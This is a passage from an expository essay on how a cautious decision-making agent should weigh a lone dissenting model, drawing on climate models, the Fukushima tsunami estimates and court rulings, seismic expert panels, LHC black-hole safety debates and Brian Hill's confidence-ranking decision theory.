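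Jiang and colleagues' formula penalises errors so heavily that a model with twice another's typical error gets 1/512 of the other's weight, which is almost the same as dropping it. They also used only nine years of data, which could mislead in the opposite direction to the earlier studies because those years include the exceptional warmth of 2023 and 2024.

A climate model that predicts too much warming can still be worth keeping. Bimpiri and colleagues found that every simulation from one such model, CanESM5, had both too much warming and too large an imbalance. But the relationship between the two was about right, and they could use it with the observed imbalance to predict the observed warming correctly.

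If Gyuleva and colleagues are right, any emissions path without drastic cuts would cause about 25% more warming than expected. Under current policies, the world would warm by about 3.25°C by 2100 instead of 2.6°C. Anadolu Agency's *World could warm 3.25C by 2100 under current policies, Swiss-German study suggests* (2026) adds that the remaining carbon budget, the amount people can still emit before passing a given temperature, would be about a fifth smaller.

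Scientists could reconsider the hot models because nobody had deleted them. An engineer who used only screened models to set the height of a sea wall in 2022 could not change that height as easily.

### The 15.7-metre tsunami at Fukushima

In July 2002, Japan's Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion, a government body, published a long-term assessment of earthquakes along the Japan Trench, which runs off the country's north-eastern coast. The assessment covered *tsunami earthquakes*, which cause much larger waves than their shaking would suggest. Three had struck along the trench in the previous 400 years, none known to have been off Fukushima, but the headquarters concluded that one could happen anywhere along the trench. It estimated the chance over 30 years at about 20% for the whole zone and about 6% for a given stretch of it.

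The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which ran the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, was using a different method that the Japan Society of Civil Engineers had published the same year. That method did not place a tsunami earthquake off Fukushima, so TEPCO expected waves of at most 5.7 metres, later revised to 6.1 metres.

In 2008, TEPCO's engineers calculated the tsunami that could result under the government's assumption. They took a model of the earthquake that had devastated the coast further north in 1896 and moved it to the sea off Fukushima. The calculated tsunami reached 15.7 metres at the plant, where the ground around four of the six reactors was only 10 metres above sea level. Another calculation that year, based on an earthquake in the year 869, gave a little over 9 metres.

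An agent that took the median of TEPCO's estimates of 6.1, 9 and 15.7 metres would have prepared for a 9-metre tsunami, which is a metre below the ground around those four reactors. It might have protected the pumps on the shore, but it would have had no reason to waterproof the buildings.

TEPCO did not use the median either. In June 2008, its engineers showed the 15.7-metre result to Sakae Muto, a senior manager in the nuclear division. At the end of July, Muto decided to ask the Society of Civil Engineers to study the government's assumption before the company acted on it. TEPCO gave the 15.7-metre figure to the nuclear regulator on 7 March 2011.

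Four days later, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake caused a tsunami that flooded the area around the reactor buildings to heights of up to about 15 metres, cut off their power and led to three meltdowns.

The lone model predicted a tsunami close to the real height, but it assumed a different earthquake. The real earthquake broke a far larger part of the trench than the assessment had considered, and its waves came over the site from a different direction, so a sea wall designed for the predicted tsunami might not have stopped the real one.

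### How the courts judged the assessment

Residents, shareholders and prosecutors took the dispute to court. Judges had to decide whether the 2002 assessment was reliable enough that TEPCO or the government should have acted on it.

| Ruling | Case | View of the assessment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo District Court, September 2019 | Criminal trial of three former executives | Not reliable enough to require them to shut down the plant | Acquittal |
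| Sendai High Court, September 2020 | Residents against the state and TEPCO | Credible enough that the government should have acted | State and TEPCO liable |
| Supreme Court, June 2022 | Residents against the state | Left undecided | State not liable |
| Tokyo District Court, July 2022 | Shareholders against former executives | Reliable enough to require protective work | Four executives owe about ¥13 trillion |
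| Tokyo High Court, January 2023 | Criminal appeal | Not reliable enough | Acquittals upheld |
| Supreme Court, March 2025 | Final criminal appeal | Did not make a tsunami above 10 metres a realistic prospect | Acquittals final |
| Tokyo High Court, June 2025 | Shareholders' case on appeal | Not a sufficient reason to require action | Damages overturned |

The Supreme Court avoided the question in 2022 because it thought the answer would have made no difference. It found, three to one, that a wall built for the predicted waves would probably not have prevented the accident. The dissenting judge thought the government should have required other protection as well.

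The courts disagreed partly because the criminal courts required proof beyond reasonable doubt. They also considered different precautions. In 2019 the Tokyo District Court asked whether the assessment justified shutting down the plant, and in 2022 it asked whether the assessment justified making the buildings watertight. An estimate too doubtful to justify an expensive precaution can still justify a cheaper one.

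If TEPCO had given the assessment a 50% chance of being right, and had assumed that a tsunami earthquake off Fukushima would cause an accident costing ¥13 trillion, it would have put the chance of an accident over 30 years at 3% and the expected loss at about ¥400 billion. Any effective precaution that cost much less would have been worth taking, even with that much doubt about the lone model. TEPCO instead sought to confirm the assessment first, and in effect gave it no weight while the study went on.

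This calculation uses the damages the court set after the accident, so it benefits from hindsight. TEPCO also faced warnings about other hazards and could not have known which warning mattered. Still, waterproofing would have helped against any large tsunami, including one from an earthquake nobody had modelled.

### The fifth ground-motion expert

In the 1980s, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Electric Power Research Institute each estimated the earthquake hazard at nuclear plants in the central and eastern United States. Livermore worked for the government's nuclear regulator, and the Institute worked for the power companies. Large earthquakes are rare there, so both relied heavily on experts' judgement.

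The two studies gave very different mean hazards for many of the same sites, though their medians were closer. Much of the difference came from one of the five experts Livermore had asked how strongly the ground would shake at a given distance from an earthquake. That expert used a model that predicted much stronger shaking than the others' models.

As in the twenty-model example, one high estimate can determine the mean without moving the median. Suppose four experts put the yearly chance of dangerous shaking at 1 in 100,000 and the fifth puts it at 1 in 1,000. The mean is about 1 in 4,800 and the median is 1 in 100,000.

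Analysts calculated the Livermore results both with and without the fifth expert, but neither figure was a comfortable basis for regulating nuclear plants. The laboratory later questioned its experts again using a better procedure, and its hazard estimates fell substantially.

The regulator, the Department of Energy and the Electric Power Research Institute then sponsored the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee, known as SSHAC, to work out how such studies should use experts. Its 1997 report, *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*, concluded that many of the worst problems came from procedure rather than from seismology. It set out several rules that affect outliers:

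- Experts should act as evaluators, who weigh all the credible models, and not as proponents, who defend their own.
- They should meet, show one another their data and challenge one another's reasoning before giving final estimates.
- The people who run the study should try to represent the range of views in the whole informed technical community, not just the views of the panel.
- They may give experts unequal weights if equal weights would misrepresent that community, but they must explain why in writing and submit the study to peer review.

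The third rule matters most for a lone expert. One person on a panel of five has 20% of the weight, even if only one specialist in a hundred shares that person's view. If the study gives that view a 1% weight instead, the mean in the example falls to about 1 in 50,000, which is still twice the others' estimate.

This rule measures how many specialists hold a view, which may have little to do with whether the view is right. It is a gentler form of trimming by disagreement, and it would shrink a correct lone expert's influence along with a mistaken one's. The second rule partly makes up for this by giving experts with good evidence a chance to persuade the others and those who have made an error a chance to find it.

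Nobody has been able to establish who was right about the shaking. In August 2011, a magnitude 5.8 earthquake in Virginia shook the North Anna nuclear plant harder than its design allowed for at some frequencies but did no serious damage. One such event can't settle the dispute. Sixty plants running for 30 years provide only 1,800 plant-years of experience, in which an event with a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 at each plant would occur 0.18 times on average.

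### Black holes at the Large Hadron Collider

In 2008, the European particle physics laboratory CERN was about to start the Large Hadron Collider. Under some speculative theories, in which space has extra dimensions, its collisions could produce microscopic black holes. Physicists expected any such black hole to evaporate almost at once, which left the question of what would happen if one didn't.

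The usual reply was that cosmic rays with more energy than the collider's beams have been hitting the Earth for billions of years without destroying it. In *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (2008), the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano pointed out a gap in this argument. A black hole made by a cosmic ray would be moving very fast and, if it had no electric charge, could pass straight through the Earth. One made in a collider might be slow enough for the Earth's gravity to hold it.

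Giddings and Mangano closed the gap in the argument with white dwarfs, the collapsed remains of stars like the Sun, which are dense enough to stop even a fast, neutral black hole. If such black holes could grow quickly enough to threaten the Earth, they would also have destroyed white dwarfs that astronomers can still see. For some of the theories, Giddings and Mangano made a similar argument from neutron stars.

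The physicist Rainer Plaga was not convinced, and in *On the potential catastrophic risk from metastable quantum-black holes produced at particle colliders* (2008) he described a black hole that gives off intense radiation as it swallows matter. In his scenario, the radiation would be the danger on Earth, and existing astronomical observations would not have revealed such black holes. He proposed precautions for operating colliders to reduce the remaining risk.

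Giddings and Mangano replied within weeks. They argued that Plaga's analysis was inconsistent because he had applied a radiation formula under conditions where it doesn't hold. With the right formula, the black hole would give off far too little power to do harm. Plaga disputed this and stood by his conclusion. CERN went ahead, and the collider has run for years without producing any black hole that physicists could detect.

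The years of safe operation are strong evidence against a model that predicted an early catastrophe, but almost none against a model that put the chance at one in a million. The better reason for setting Plaga's model aside, already available in 2008, was a specific fault in its derivation. That reason did not depend on how many physicists disagreed with him.

### When the safety case may be wrong

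Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg used the collider to make a more general point in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). A safety report may calculate that the chance of disaster is one in a billion, but that figure applies only if the report's argument is sound. The argument could rest on a false theory, a poor model of the situation or a plain mistake in the calculation. The full probability is

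P(disaster) = P(disaster | sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster | flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and that if it is, the chance of disaster is 1 in 10,000. The possibility of a flaw then adds a 1 in 10 million chance of disaster, a hundred times the risk the report calculated. Making the calculation more precise would barely change the total. Checking the argument for errors, or finding a second argument that doesn't share its assumptions, could reduce it a great deal.

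Experts do make such mistakes. In 1954, the American hydrogen bomb test Castle Bravo released about two and a half times as much energy as its designers expected, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not react.

Ord and his co-authors praised the thoroughness of the collider's safety analysis but thought that it should not settle whether the collider was safe. They did not conclude that the collider was dangerous.

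This is a strong argument against treating models' agreement that something is safe as proof that it is. If nineteen models put a risk at one in a billion and all depend on the same theory, the chance that the theory is wrong may matter more than the risk they calculate. An agent could then have reason for caution even if none of its models predicted disaster.

But the argument gives little support to any particular lone model. A flaw in the safety case doesn't make disaster likely, since a bad argument can have a true conclusion. How much a flaw matters depends on P(disaster | flawed), which is very hard to estimate. If it were one in a billion, a flaw would make almost no difference. Warnings can also be flawed, and Plaga's paper was surely more likely to contain an error than an analysis that many physicists had checked.

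### The warnings that people forget

Because of *selection bias*, the minority's success rate in cases like these is a misleading estimate of the chance that the next lone model is right. People remember a warning when the disaster follows, and courts and commissions then document it in detail. Most warnings that aren't followed by a disaster leave little record.

Suppose that lone models predict disaster 1,000 times and are right 20 times, or 2% of the time. If people remember 90% of the correct predictions and 2% of the mistaken ones, they remember 18 correct predictions and about 20 mistaken ones, so lone models seem to be right nearly half the time. In the twenty-model example, where the break-even weight was about 3%, an agent that used the remembered rate would decline to act even though the true rate is low enough to justify acting.

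Some failed predictions drew public attention at the time. The American business consultant Iben Browning predicted about a 50% chance of a major earthquake near New Madrid, Missouri, around 3 December 1990. Seismologists rejected his method, but schools closed and reporters gathered in the town. The predicted earthquake did not happen. Few people outside the region and the field of seismology now mention him when they discuss experts who stood alone.

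The bias can also work the other way, because a warning that people heed may prevent the disaster that would have made it famous. For example, far fewer people have heard of the Tokai No. 2 nuclear plant, south of Fukushima, than of the Fukushima plant. Tokai's owner raised the wall around its seawater pumps from 4.9 to 6.1 metres after the local government published a new tsunami estimate in 2007. The tsunami of 2011 reached about 5.4 metres there. Water got in through gaps in the wall that workers had not finished sealing and disabled one pump, but the others kept working and the operators shut the reactor down safely.

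## Rules between keeping every model and dropping outliers

The owner of the Tokai plant could raise its sea wall before deciding whether the new tsunami estimate was right. A cautious agent also has options between following a lone model and discarding it. It can use the model only when a lot is at stake, treat the prediction as a reason to investigate, or leave the model out of ordinary estimates but still prepare for the disaster.

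### Larger sets for higher stakes

Brian Hill, a decision theorist at HEC Paris, has developed a theory in which the size of the model set depends on the decision. *Confidence and decision* (Hill, 2013) starts with a regional governor who must decide whether to allow a factory whose fumes could damage nearby maize. The experts disagree, but the governor accepts "at most 1 in 100,000" as a fair summary of the chance that fumes reach the fields, and approves the factory. The project falls through, and someone proposes growing genetically modified maize on the same land. The chance that its pollen reaches other farms is the same, because it depends on the same weather, but the benefits and the possible harm are both a thousand times greater.

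A governor who maximises expected utility has to approve both projects or neither. Hill thinks it is reasonable to approve the factory and refuse the maize, because people can be sure enough of an estimate to use it in a small decision but not in a serious one.

In the formal version, the agent has a *confidence ranking*, a series of model sets in which each contains the one before:

C₁ ⊂ C₂ ⊂ … ⊂ Cₙ

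The agent holds a judgement, such as "the chance of disaster is below 1%", at a given level of confidence if every model in that level's set agrees with it. The larger sets support fewer judgements, but the agent holds those with more confidence. (Strictly, each set also contains all the weighted averages of its members, which doesn't change the worst case.)

A *cautiousness coefficient*, D, assigns a set to each level of stakes, and never assigns a smaller set to higher stakes. Hill mainly studies a version in which the stakes of an action *f*, written σ(*f*), depend on its worst possible outcome. The agent then applies maximin within the chosen set:

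value of *f* = the lowest E_p[u(*f*)] for any *p* in D(σ(*f*))

*Incomplete preferences and confidence* (Hill, 2016) changes Bewley's unanimity rule in the same way. The agent prefers *f* to *g* only if *f* has the higher expected utility under every model in the set that corresponds to the stakes of the choice.

Suppose that in the twenty-model example, the inner set contains the nineteen optimistic models and the outer set contains all twenty. The agent uses the inner set when an action's worst outcome is −10 or better, and the outer set otherwise. The action could lose 100, so the agent uses all twenty models, finds that the lowest expected value is −29.3 and keeps the status quo. If the gains and losses are divided by 100, the action either gains 0.01 or loses 1. The agent then uses only the nineteen optimistic models, values the action at about +0.009 and takes it. Under the ordinary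 unanimity rule, the agent would reject both actions because of the lone model.

This lets the agent make minor decisions. Above the threshold, however, the lone model's veto is as strong as before, no matter how little weight the model has, unless the agent excludes barely credible models from the outer set.

Some philosophers would call it irrational to accept a bet and refuse a larger one at the same odds. Hill (2018), in *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making*, replies that the agent's beliefs stay the same and only how much confidence it requires in them changes. Hill also shows that the rule does not expose the agent to a Dutch book, a set of bets that together guarantee a loss.

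A more practical problem is that an agent can reach a grave outcome by small steps. Hill imagines someone who has seen fifteen draws from an urn, nine of them black. This person accepts a bet that pays $15 on black and loses $10 on white, but can't decide whether to accept one that pays $1.5 million on black and loses $1 million on white. But they may prefer each slightly larger bet to the one before, from the small bet up to the large one. Hill finds this plausible and weakens the assumption of transitivity to allow it.

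This would be a loophole for a cautious agent. If the agent took the small action 100 times, each one would pass, but if the lone model were right, their combined expected loss would be 29.3, the same as for the action the agent refused. The designer therefore has to assign stakes to whole plans rather than single steps.

### Pricing a hurricane policy

*Making confident decisions with model ensembles* (Roussos, Bradley and Frigg, 2021) applies Hill's theory to hurricane insurance in the United States. Insurers buy forecasts from specialist firms, and one of the leading ones, Risk Management Solutions, averages 13 models that disagree about the science. Some treat the quiet 1970s and 1980s as part of a natural cycle that could return. Others attribute the quiet to particles in the air, mainly from volcanoes, and forecast more hurricanes.

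The weights in such an average depend on how well each model reproduces past storms, but the standard database has only about 300 storms, a third of them major. Some insurers distrust the average and multiply it by a safety factor, but they have no principled way to choose the factor.

Roussos and colleagues illustrate the alternative with ten invented models of the chance that a hurricane strikes Fort Lauderdale in a given year. In order of past performance, the models put it at 0.70%, 0.71%, 0.68%, 0.74%, 0.76%, 0.61%, 0.83%, 0.86%, 0.91% and 0.92%. Starting with the best model and adding the others one at a time gives ten nested ranges. Roussos and colleagues group these into three levels of confidence and use the narrowest range in each:

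- low confidence: 0.70% (one model)
- medium confidence: 0.68% to 0.76% (five models)
- high confidence: 0.61% to 0.91% (nine models)

The insurer sells a single policy that pays $100,000 if a hurricane strikes. The price has to cover the expected payout and $5,000 a year for the capital the insurer must hold. The policy is the insurer's whole business, but no lives depend on it, so Roussos and colleagues put the stakes at 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. They assume a moderately cautious insurer, who would require medium confidence at those stakes. The highest hurricane probability in the medium-confidence range is 0.76%, and the insurer bases the price on that figure.

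The last column of the table shows each policy's price if twenty policies share the cost of capital. The high-confidence prices follow from the formula in the original example, which does not include them.

| Method | Chance of a hurricane | Minimum price, one policy | Minimum price, each of twenty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | 0.72% | $5,720 | $970 |
| Medium confidence | 0.76% | $5,760 | $1,010 |
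| High confidence | 0.91% | $5,910 | $1,160 |
| Weighted average, doubled | 1.44% | $6,440 | $1,690 |

With twenty policies, the medium-confidence price is 4.1% above the price from averaging and 40% below the doubled price. Caution still raises the price somewhat, but the amount now depends on how much the models disagree and how much is at stake.

An insurer might object that the average of the models sometimes predicts better than any single model. Roussos and colleagues reply that this judgement relies on the same limited data and on a debatable choice of scoring rule. They accept the average as the centre of the ranking, as long as the insurer uses wider ranges around it when the stakes are higher.

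The insurer uses the narrowest range in each level, so even the high-confidence range leaves out the most pessimistic model. In this example, that changes the price by only $10 because the ten estimates are close together. If that model's estimate had been 30%, including it would have raised the price to $35,000, while leaving it out would have kept the price at $5,910. Similarly, if the top level in the twenty-model example covered both the set of nineteen and the set of twenty, the agent would never consult the lone model. To make sure that it does, the designer has to give the full set its own level.

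### Who ranks the models?

Hill proposes that experts supply the confidence ranking and policy makers decide how much confidence each decision needs. Hill illustrates the ranking with a scientific community that has leading scientists at the centre, then full professors, then all active researchers, then everyone else. A dissenter in the outermost group would count only in the most serious decisions. That is better than not counting at all, but the order reflects seniority, which may have little to do with who is right.

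Experts may also mean different things by "high confidence". *Confidence in Belief, Weight of Evidence and Uncertainty Reporting* (Hill, 2019) proposes a common scale based on draws from an urn. The urn holds 20 balls, each red or blue, and half of the draws so far have been red. The more draws there are, the surer anyone should be that the chance of red is at least 40%. An expert rates their confidence in a forecast by giving the number of draws that would make them equally sure of this. Two experts who both answer 100 have the same confidence. The scale makes their reports comparable, but it can't show whether either expert's confidence is justified.

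For computer models, Roussos and colleagues recommend ranking by past performance if there is enough data. If there isn't, which they suspect is true for hurricanes, they would rank models by their distance from the best one, though they concede that distance may have nothing to do with quality. In low-stakes decisions, this rule would exclude a lone dissenting model for disagreeing, just as trimming does. It would also rank a model that put the chance of disaster at 2% ahead of one that put it at 30%, so the more alarming a model is, the higher the stakes must be before the agent consults it.

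An agent that can calculate posterior weights could rank its models by weight instead. The rule would then resemble Cohen and Hutter's, with a β that rises with the stakes. For example, the agent might consult a lone model with 1% of the weight only about grave decisions, but it would consult one with 60% about every decision.

Sometimes no ranking is defensible. Roussos and colleagues discuss some scientists' view that climate models give only a range of outcomes that nobody can rule out, and that the true range may be wider. On that view, even the full set of models deserves low confidence, and a grave decision might require considering every probability from 0 to 1. The worst case in the twenty-model example would then be −100, and the agent would refuse to act even if all twenty models predicted safety.

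A single ranking may also be too crude, because an expert can be reliable on one question and not on another. *Confidence, aggregation and decision* (Hill, 2026) describes two central bankers considering a rise in interest rates. Laura, who specialises in the labour market, sees a 90% chance that the rise does little harm to jobs and a 10% chance that it does little harm to property. Ray, who specialises in property, puts these chances at 10% and 90%. Both treat the two outcomes as independent, so each puts the chance of little harm to both at 9%, and any weighted average of those two figures is also 9%. Using Laura's estimate for jobs and Ray's for property, and still treating the outcomes as independent, gives 81%.

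Hill's newer method lets confidence in a person or a model vary with the question. That would suit a lone model that predicts most things badly but is the best available guide to the disputed action, like the climate models that predicted too much warming but simulated monsoons well.

### Raising the stakes to get consulted

If the stakes depend on the worst outcome any model predicts, an adversary can raise them by planting a model that predicts a worse outcome. Suppose the twentieth model is planted, and the agent is considering the small action that yields +0.01 or −1. The agent would leave the planted model out if it predicted a loss of 1. But if it predicts a loss of 1,000, the stakes pass the threshold of 10, so the agent consults all twenty models, and the planted model's prediction blocks the action.

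Hill's definition excludes an outcome only if it affects none of the agent's preferences. An outcome that only one model in the outermost set predicts would affect some high-stakes choice, so the definition includes it.

Hill lists five ways to measure stakes without endorsing any of them. One that would resist this attack counts only the outcomes below some threshold and multiplies each by its probability under one chosen model. If the agent chose an optimistic model that gave the planted disaster a one-in-a-billion chance, the predicted loss of 1,000 would add only 0.000001 to the stakes. But this measure would also discount a lone model's prediction when it was correct. The optimistic models gave the real disaster a 0.1% chance, so its loss of 100 would add only 0.1 to the stakes, and the agent would probably treat a catastrophic action as a minor one.

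Designers could instead set the stakes for each type of action in advance, regardless of what the models predict. They might class deleting backed-up files as minor and releasing a chemical as grave. An adversary couldn't change these categories by planting a model, but the agent would miss a danger in an action the designers had thought harmless.

### A veto that starts an inquiry

Another rule would require the agent to pause and investigate when only one model predicts disaster, rather than abandon the action. The agent could run a test for which that model and the others predict different results, or ask the mentor. Investigating uses resources, so the agent needs to know how much the answer would improve its decision.

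If the twenty models have equal weights, the lone model has 5%, acting is worth −0.61, and the agent's best choice without further information is the status quo, worth 0. Suppose a perfect test could reveal whether the lone model is right. There is a 95% chance that the test would clear the action, which would then be worth 0.899, and a 5% chance that the agent would hold back. With the test, the agent can therefore expect

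0.95 × 0.899 + 0.05 × 0 ≈ 0.85

This is 0.85 more than it can expect without the test, so it should be willing to pay up to 0.85 for it.

Real tests make mistakes. Suppose the test supports the lone model 95% of the time if the model is right and 5% of the time if it is wrong. The agent acts only if the result is reassuring, and can expect

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.899 − 0.05 × 0.05 × 29.3 ≈ 0.74

The table repeats the calculation for other weights.

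| Weight of the lone model | Best choice without a test | Value of a perfect test | Value of the 95% test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Do not act | 0.63 | 0.16 |
| 5% | Do not act | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| 1% | Act | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| One in a billion | Act | 0.00000003 | 0 |

A test is worth most when the lone model's weight is near the break-even figure of about 3%, where the decision is closest. At a weight of 30%, the imperfect test is worth much less than the perfect one because a false reassurance would be so damaging. At one in a billion, the imperfect test is worthless because even an alarming result would raise the lone model's weight to only 19 in a billion, and the agent would act anyway.

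A test is also worth at most about 0.90, the value of the best action it could allow. No prediction, however terrible, can therefore justify giving up more than that to run a test. An adversary who planted a model could waste some of the agent's time, but couldn't delay the agent indefinitely by making the model predict a larger loss.

The agent still needs a rule for using the result. After a reassuring result from the 95% test, a lone model that began with 5% of the weight would have 0.28%. An agent that averages its models would now act, but one that requires unanimity would not, because the lone model would remain in the set and the test would not change the agent's decision.

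### When delay is costly or no test exists

Hill (2015), in *Confidence as a Source of Deferral*, gives a rule for decisions that the agent can put off at a price:

1. If one option is best according to every model in the set that the decision calls for, the agent takes it.
2. If the models disagree, the agent defers, as long as this costs less than a limit that rises with the confidence the decision requires.
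3. If deferring costs more than the limit, the agent follows the single model at the centre of its ranking.

Hill also combines this rule with the value of information. If the agent lacks enough confidence to decide, then

value of deferring = value of the information gained + cost of deciding without enough confidence

Hill describes the last term as psychological. It could help explain why investors pay fund managers whose information isn't worth the fee. A designer has less reason to include it, since it would make the agent spend resources on inquiries from which it learns little. But a small value for the term might make sense if the agent's weights were unreliable.

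The reservoir example shows why an agent should limit the expected loss it accepts to investigate a model. Model X predicts a flood if the agent lowers the water, and model Y predicts a burst dam if it doesn't. With equal weights, each has a 5% chance of being right. A perfect test of X would prevent a loss of 30 if X is right, so it would reduce the expected loss by 1.5. Suppose the test takes a week, and waiting that long adds an expected loss of 100 if Y is right. The delay then adds 5 to the overall expected loss, more than three times the reduction from the test, so the agent should lower the water at once.

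Hill's last step would also lead the agent to lower the water, because the central model would be one of the eighteen that favour doing so. But in the twenty-model example, the central model is one of the nineteen optimistic models. If the drawbacks of delay were too great, the agent would act, and the one model that predicts disaster would have no influence, even though the decision was grave enough for the agent to consult it.

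Hill mentions an alternative last step, applying maximin to the set of models appropriate to the stakes. The agent would then keep the status quo in the twenty-model example and still lower the water in the reservoir. This seems the better choice for a cautious agent, although one model is again enough to rule out an option whenever the status quo is safe and time is short.

Without a safe test, pausing helps only if the mentor knows something the agent doesn't. An inquiry rule therefore needs a deadline and a default for when the deadline passes. The lone model can only delay the action if the default is to act, but it can block the action permanently if the default is to hold back.

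### Estimating with the core, planning with the outliers

An agent can also make its ordinary estimates with a core set of models and keep the outliers for *stress tests*, in which it works out what would happen if an unlikely and harmful prediction came true. Hausfather and his co-authors gave climate researchers similar advice about the hot models.

In the twenty-model example, the core set of nineteen values the action at +0.90. The agent then supposes that the lone model is right and looks for a precaution. Suppose a backup costs 0.2 and would reduce the loss in a disaster from 100 to 1. If *p* is the chance of disaster, acting with the backup is worth

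(1 − *p*) × 1 + *p* × (−1) − 0.2 = 0.8 − 2*p*

This comes to about +0.80 under the nineteen models and +0.20 under the lone model. The action now scores above the status quo under all twenty, so it would pass even the unanimity rule.

An agent that used only the core set would not buy the backup, because at a 0.1% chance of disaster the backup saves 0.1 on average and costs 0.2. The backup becomes worth buying once the lone model has more than about 0.34% of the weight, roughly a ninth of the weight needed to justify refusing the action. A lone model can therefore have too little weight to justify refusing an action but enough to justify insuring against the disaster it predicts.

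The stress test needs to be able to change the decision. TEPCO's engineers in effect ran one when they calculated a 15.7-metre tsunami, but the company kept relying on its ordinary estimate. However, if a failed stress test always blocked the action, the lone model could again block it just by predicting disaster. One compromise is a fixed budget that the agent spends on the precautions that most reduce the predicted losses.

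An adversary could plant models to divert that budget towards imaginary disasters, though the waste could never exceed the budget. Either a planted model or a correct one could also predict that every available precaution will fail. If a disaster would also destroy the backup, a contingency plan can't help, and the agent has to decide whether the lone model is credible enough to justify stopping the action.
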